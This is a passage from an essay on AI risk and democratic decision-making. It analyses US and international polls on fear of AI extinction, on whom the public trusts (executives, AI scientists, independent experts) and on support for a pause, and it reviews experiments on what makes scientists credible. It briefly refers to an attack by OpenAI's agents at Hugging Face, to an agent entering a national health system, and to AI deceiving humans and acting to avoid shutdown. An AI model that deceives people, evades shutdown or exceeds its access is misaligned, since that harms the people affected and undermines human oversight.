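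An assembly could not have worked out what 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were doing at Hugging Face in July, but it could have decided beforehand whether a company may turn off its models' safeguards for a test, and what protection must replace them. It could also decide how soon a company must tell a government such as Australia's that an agent has entered the country's health system.

A representative panel of forty citizens can add evidence about what people want and what they are willing to risk, and people are the authorities on those questions. But the panel can't make the chance of extinction 1% by voting for that figure. If its members chose 1% after hearing good evidence, the result would be forty more estimates, mostly from people who know less than those who briefed them.

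An assembly that resembles the public still isn't accountable to it, so its conclusions need approval from people who are, or from the voters themselves. In 2017 an Irish citizens' assembly recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and the following year 66% of voters agreed in a referendum. Switzerland has a more direct route, because any campaign that collects 100,000 signatures within 18 months can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment.

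## Whom the public trusts on AI risk, and for what reasons

Voters in a referendum on AI would mostly have to rely on what other people had told them. Philosophers can argue about whom those voters should believe, but finding out whom they do believe takes surveys and experiments. The public's trust in a speaker is also different from the speaker's trustworthiness, meaning whether the speaker deserves that trust. People can trust a plausible salesman who doesn't deserve it, or fail to trust an honest researcher.

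American opinion on AI risk looked rather inconsistent in September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Some of the most prominent people raising that possibility ran AI companies, but 74% of respondents had "not so much" trust in the leaders of those companies or none. At least 47% of respondents must have given both answers, so at least 64% of the people who were worried (47 out of 73) distrusted the executives.

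The two answers are consistent if people can fear AI without trusting executives, and there are at least three ways they might. They may hear the warnings as confessions, they may have become afraid without listening to experts at all, or they may feel a general unease about AI that shows in their answers whatever the pollster asks.

### Warnings heard as confessions

People usually believe an admission that seems to hurt the person making it, though most Americans expect researchers to withhold such admissions. In a February 2023 survey described in *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress*, 84% were confident that scientists give the public trustworthy information about their field. But 70% thought scientists will not publish a finding that runs counter to the interests of the organization behind the study.

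Distrust of AI companies can make their warnings more convincing if listeners expect the companies to play down danger. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 2% chance of being real, and that an executive would warn the public in 30% of cases where the danger was real but only 3% of cases where it was not. The likelihood ratio is 10, so a warning raises her estimate to 10/59, or about 17%. Her low opinion of executives makes their reassurances nearly worthless and their warnings more alarming. The effect would reverse if she thought executives frighten people to sell AI.

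Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for *POLITICO* from 13 to 15 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% said such statements are marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. In the same poll, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate.

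Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". That goes a little further than the poll does, because people can believe someone is sincere without believing they are right. About a quarter of respondents also chose neither answer.

Still, the result fits the idea that the executives' warnings are a confession. Anyone who thinks executives expect their product to endanger humanity but keep building it has good reason to distrust them. If people distrust executives because they believe the warnings and object to the building, respondents who think the leaders are sincere should be more afraid than those who call the warnings marketing, and at least as distrustful. Pollsters could check this by asking the same people both questions.

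### Fear without the experts

In an October poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports the poll and quotes an explanation that Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, gave the Associated Press. "There was a movie called 'Terminator,' where the robots came back and killed everybody," he said, adding that people relate to that.

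Many Americans were worried before this year's warnings. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could cause the end of humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. If people were simply responding to experts' warnings, concern should have risen in both groups. Perhaps party loyalty affected which warnings they took seriously, although President Trump's dismissals in September came too late to explain most of a three-year trend.

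Americans who don't use AI are more pessimistic about it than heavy users, and they have heard less about it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,320 American adults from June and July. Of those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected its effect on the country over the next ten years to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. Only 53% of the non-users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 91% of heavy users. This suggests that much of the pessimism doesn't come from following the experts, though some non-users may avoid AI because they already dislike it. The pattern doesn't hold across age groups. Adults under 30 had heard a great deal about AI, and 47% of them expected a negative effect, compared with 30% of people over 65.

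A survey for the Future of Life Institute, described in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), tested how well respondents knew what AI can already do. Of those who scored high, 79% thought the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored low. People who know more about AI therefore seem to worry more about it, but the test awarded points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and take actions to avoid being shut down. People who believe those things are likely to find AI frightening, so the test partly measured fear of AI, which the scores were supposed to explain.

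Experts may also have influenced people who never listened to them directly, such as someone who hears Hinton's opinion on extinction from a relative. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites Neri and Cozman's argument that experts' public statements amplify fears of existential risk, which may stem more from those statements than from actual events.

### General unease

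The third explanation is that a question about human survival mostly measures a dislike of AI that has little to do with extinction. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or governments, whereas Coxon and Hubinger were warning mainly about AI that nobody controls.

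General attitudes also changed little after the news. In the same poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac University Poll describes this as little changed since March, although the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all came in between. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed most of its panel twice, about four months apart, and the correlation between people's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64. That is fairly high for a survey question and suggests a settled attitude.

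However, people expect AI to help in some areas and do harm in others, which they would not do if they had only a vague distaste for it. In the spring wave of the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one. In the summer wave, 6% expected a positive effect on privacy and 69% a negative one.

The three explanations probably apply to different people, and the polls can't show how many people each one fits. Only the confession theory explains why so many respondents consider the executives sincere. The other two explain why so much of the public's fear is about different things than the executives fear. Researchers should therefore be careful about citing the 73% as a sign that the public accepts their claims.

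### Which sources people say they trust

Quinnipiac's question about company leaders did not specify what people might trust them to do. Other surveys were more specific and covered both kinds of authority. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) summarizes the oldest, by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the University of Oxford. For the largest, Anthropic (2026) hired YouGov to question nearly 52,000 Americans. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents the institute's own survey. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports one by Pew Research Center, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) has the latest figures from an annual series on business.

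| Survey | Sample and dates | Trust to do what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, in Campus Technology | 2,000 US adults, published January 2019 | Build AI | University researchers 50%, US military 49% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | Give guidance on AI safety | 69% chose university or non-profit AI researchers or international bodies; companies scored much lower |
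| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, 1 November to 11 December 2025 | Make decisions about how AI is developed and used | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, international bodies 20%, state and local government 19%, AI companies 15% |
| Pew, in The Next Web | 5,119 US adults, 17 to 23 February 2026 | Companies: develop and use AI responsibly. Government: regulate it effectively | 59% had little or no confidence in companies, 67% in the government |
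| Gallup | US adults, 2026 | Businesses: use AI responsibly | 27% trusted them "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 |

The Future of Life Institute has an interest in these results because it is a non-profit that works on AI risk, and it benefits from a finding that the public trusts non-profit researchers. It also published them three days before releasing its call to prohibit superintelligence. The survey gave respondents a description of superhuman AI, including the claim that many AI researchers believe it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description mentioned arguments on both sides, but it would have alarmed some people.

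Anthropic had the opposite interest and found much the same order. Of the five institutions it asked about, independent experts came first by more than 20 points and AI companies came last. Because the two sponsors had opposite interests, neither one's bias is a good explanation for the result they share.

The top-ranked categories are vague, though. Hardly anyone objects to "independent experts" in the abstract, and each respondent could picture a different kind of person. The surveys also have no clear category for the people who started the argument in September, since Hubinger is a researcher who works for a company and Coxon had just left one. The institute's survey grouped company engineers with company executives, so it can't show whether the public would trust an alarmed engineer more than an executive. The questions about making decisions also don't measure who people think is right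 about the danger.

About one in five people in the institute's survey trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The share was 30% among people very concerned about AI's long-term effects, and 35% among those who had never used AI. A more credible spokesman may not help with people who trust nobody.

Distrust of companies has grown fastest among the young. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%. Reassurance is unlikely to restore their trust. Polling by Blue Rose Research (2026) found that voters were suspicious when government and technology industry leaders promised that AI would create gains for everybody.

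*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey that asked about science more broadly. It questioned 2,519 adults online from 7 to 16 October 2025. Republicans and Democrats rated the risks of AI almost identically, but they differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. This disagreement is therefore more relevant to scientists' disinterestedness and democratic standing than to their expertise.

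Eom and colleagues also sorted people by what they call the cultural authority of science. High scorers regard science as a reliable source of knowledge, think scientists should take part in public decisions, and expect science to benefit society. Among them, 75% supported AI research, compared with 50% of low scorers, and they were about twice as likely to think AI very beneficial for society. But they were no more likely to think it very or extremely risky for society (48%, compared with 53% of low scorers). A year before Coxon's posts, at least, people who respected scientists more were more enthusiastic about AI, but respect for scientists had little connection with alarm about it.

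### How AI scientists compare with other scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what people think of AI researchers. It asked American adults from a randomly sampled national panel to rate 13 statements from 1 to 5, grouped under five dimensions: credibility, prudence, unbiasedness, self-correction and benefit. In November 2023, 1,538 adults answered about climate scientists. Then 1,555 adults in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025 answered about AI scientists and scientists in general.

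The table averages the published scores within each dimension. A higher score is always more favourable, even where the statement describes a fault. The last column matches each dimension with the nearest of the six grounds for authority.

| Dimension | What the statements cover | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Nearest ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
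| Credibility | Being competent and trustworthy, sharing the respondent's values | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | Technical expertise, and partly democratic standing |
| Prudence | Causing unintended consequences, cutting corners, feeling superior | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 | None directly |
| Unbiasedness | Bias in their own area, ability to overcome it | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | Disinterestedness |
| Self-correction | Catching mistakes, taking responsibility, preventing fraud | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | Outside verification |
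| Benefit | Helping the country and the respondent | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.4 | Democratic standing, loosely |

Agreement among experts and a record of correct predictions have no counterpart in the scale.

Walter and colleagues attribute AI scientists' poor overall rating mainly to low scores for prudence, especially on the statement about unintended consequences. AI scientists scored 2.33 on that statement in 2025, the lowest of their 13 scores. This was 0.66 below climate scientists, the largest gap between the two groups. Media coverage of AI has become more negative and focuses more on its dangers, which may partly explain the low rating, but the researchers did not test whether the coverage caused it.

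Their figures also support a broader explanation. AI scientists trailed climate scientists by almost as much on trustworthiness (0.65) and shared values (0.64). They trailed scientists in general by more on trustworthiness (0.59) than on unintended consequences (0.52). On prudence as a whole, they were only about 0.2 below scientists in general, a smaller gap than on credibility, unbiasedness or benefit.

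AI scientists' highest rating from the public was 3.65, for competence. Their rating for catching mistakes was within 0.15 of the rating for scientists in general. Americans therefore seem fairly willing to accept that AI researchers know their subject, but much less willing to accept that they are honest, unbiased or on the public's side.

However, people can give AI scientists a low mark on unintended consequences and still believe their warnings. Coxon and Hubinger both say that AI research may have terrible consequences that nobody intends, and anyone who believes them should give AI scientists a very low mark on this statement. The scale measures how people regard a field, and a survey would need another question to find out whether they believe what the field's members say about its dangers.

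Walter and colleagues also found that in 2025 political ideology explained 2% of the variation in people's views of AI scientists, compared with 17% for scientists in general and 31% for climate scientists in 2023. They conclude that AI has not yet become a partisan issue in the United States. More recent YouGov figures show a 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives in fear of extinction. This is a different measure, but it suggests that the conclusion may not hold for much longer.

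### What changes trust, in experiments

Polls can't show why people trust someone. To find out, researchers give randomly chosen groups the same message with one detail changed, such as who paid for the research. They have done this for medicine, climate change, environmental research and COVID-19. None of the experiments on disclosure, uncertainty and advocacy described here was about AI, so applying their results to AI takes some guesswork.

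Disclosing industry funding lowers trust in research. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* reviews earlier experiments in which people thought less of research, and trusted the researchers less, when they learned that industry had funded it. Larger financial conflicts had a larger effect in those experiments. In the paper's own experiments, people were randomly assigned to read about one of 15 combinations of research partners, and they saw the research as less legitimate when the partners included a company.

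*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* compared several ways of attacking a scientist. Alleging a conflict of interest made people less inclined to accept the scientist's claim, by about as much as alleging fraud did. Calling the scientist poorly educated or sloppy made no measurable difference. If the same is true of AI, calling Coxon's warning a marketing stunt would damage its credibility more than questioning his credentials would. This would fit the Annenberg scores, in which AI scientists look competent but biased.

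These effects are reasonable up to a point, since sponsorship does influence findings. But the experiments do not distinguish conflicts of interest that give someone a reason to make a claim from those that give them a reason not to. An employee who warns about their employer's product may have the second kind.

Admitting uncertainty reduces public trust much less than many experts fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field trial on the BBC News website, using short texts on subjects such as immigration and climate change. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the text expressed it in words rather than numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*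 (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 participants. Giving a numerical range made the number seem slightly less trustworthy and had no effect on trust in its source.

Hubinger could probably have given a range instead of "more than 10%" without losing much credibility. But these experiments used fairly narrow ranges around things that people can count. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction somewhere between 1% and 60% is admitting to far more uncertainty, and readers might react quite differently.

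The effects of recommending a policy are more mixed. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a post by a fictional climate scientist. Some versions only reported a finding, and others called for action. Participants found the scientist no less credible when he urged limits on emissions from coal plants, but less credible when he recommended building more nuclear plants. The specific policy evidently mattered more than whether he advocated one at all.

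In two experiments described in *Values in environmental research*, acknowledging values tended to reduce a fictional scientist's credibility, but the effect depended on whether the reader shared those values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against them. The scientist discussed the chemical bisphenol A, assessing the evidence in one experiment and recommending a policy in the other. This is a problem for anyone who agrees with Heather Douglas that researchers should declare the value judgments in their work, because being honest about them may make researchers less persuasive.

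Scientists can seem partisan just for discussing a risk, even if they recommend nothing. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* reports a 2015 experiment in which Americans sometimes inferred a scientist's politics from the risk the scientist chose to discuss, which affected how credible they found the scientist. If people come to associate fear of AI with liberals, conservatives may start to discount researchers simply for raising the subject.

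The evidence on AI itself is much thinner. Field's short warning passage barely changed his respondents' opinions, and the audience at Harvard became more worried after hearing Soares. But neither study varied the speaker, so they don't show what makes a speaker believable. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing several groups the same warning and attributing it to an employee with shares, an employee who had resigned and lost them, a university professor, or an outside evaluator. They could then ask each group separate questions about how dangerous AI is, whether the speaker is sincere, and who should decide what happens next.

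### Wording, and countries other than the United States

None of these results shows who deserves to be believed. In 2018 Americans trusted the military to build AI almost exactly as much as they trusted university researchers, but this reflects the military's reputation and isn't evidence of its skill with neural networks. The public also trusts university researchers, though they lack most of the evidence because they usually can't see inside the companies. A campaign to increase trust in AI researchers would do harm if they were wrong. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be to place trust well, which sometimes means withdrawing it.

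Poll results also depend heavily on the question. Three recent surveys asked Americans about halting the development of advanced AI:

| Survey | Choice offered | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Whether to support an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe | 64% |
| *POLITICO*, September 2026 | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because of the benefits | 48% |
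| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options, including a halt until developers can establish safety and a slowdown | 30%, with another 47% for slowing down |

Fear of AI rose over that year, so opinion probably didn't move that far against a halt. It seems more likely that many people who want caution accept a pause when it is the only cautious option but prefer a slowdown when a poll offers one. A campaigner could quote 64% and a company 30%, each from a real poll.

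The questions about danger vary just as much. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a campaign group's survey of 2,000 adults from 6 to 11 September 2025, asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". 63% said yes. Such vivid examples make "yes" an easy answer, so it is surprising that 17% said no. By contrast, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how much they worried about AI in everyday life, and estimated that 72% worried little or not at all. The two findings are compatible, because people can believe in a grave danger and seldom think about it.

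Different groups can respond differently even to identical wording. Kestin and Soares compare two surveys that used the exact sentence from the 2023 statement on extinction. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, and the following year about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

Most of this research comes from the United States, where people are unusually pessimistic about AI. The Manila Times (2026) reports that people in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden are far more excited about it, and links this to confidence in institutions. In the Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual international survey, at least half the respondents in each of those countries said they trusted their government. The link is plausible but hard to prove by comparing a few countries that also differ in wealth, age and many other ways. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than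 Their Prophets* describes a survey in nine European countries, where people used AI, saw its benefits and preferred rules to bans. Men were more positive than women in all nine.

Trust in government could affect how people react to a warning. Americans who doubt that the federal government can regulate AI may find Hubinger's figure frightening because they don't expect anyone to act on it. A Swede might assume that the authorities will deal with the risk, and so could believe Hubinger completely but worry much less.
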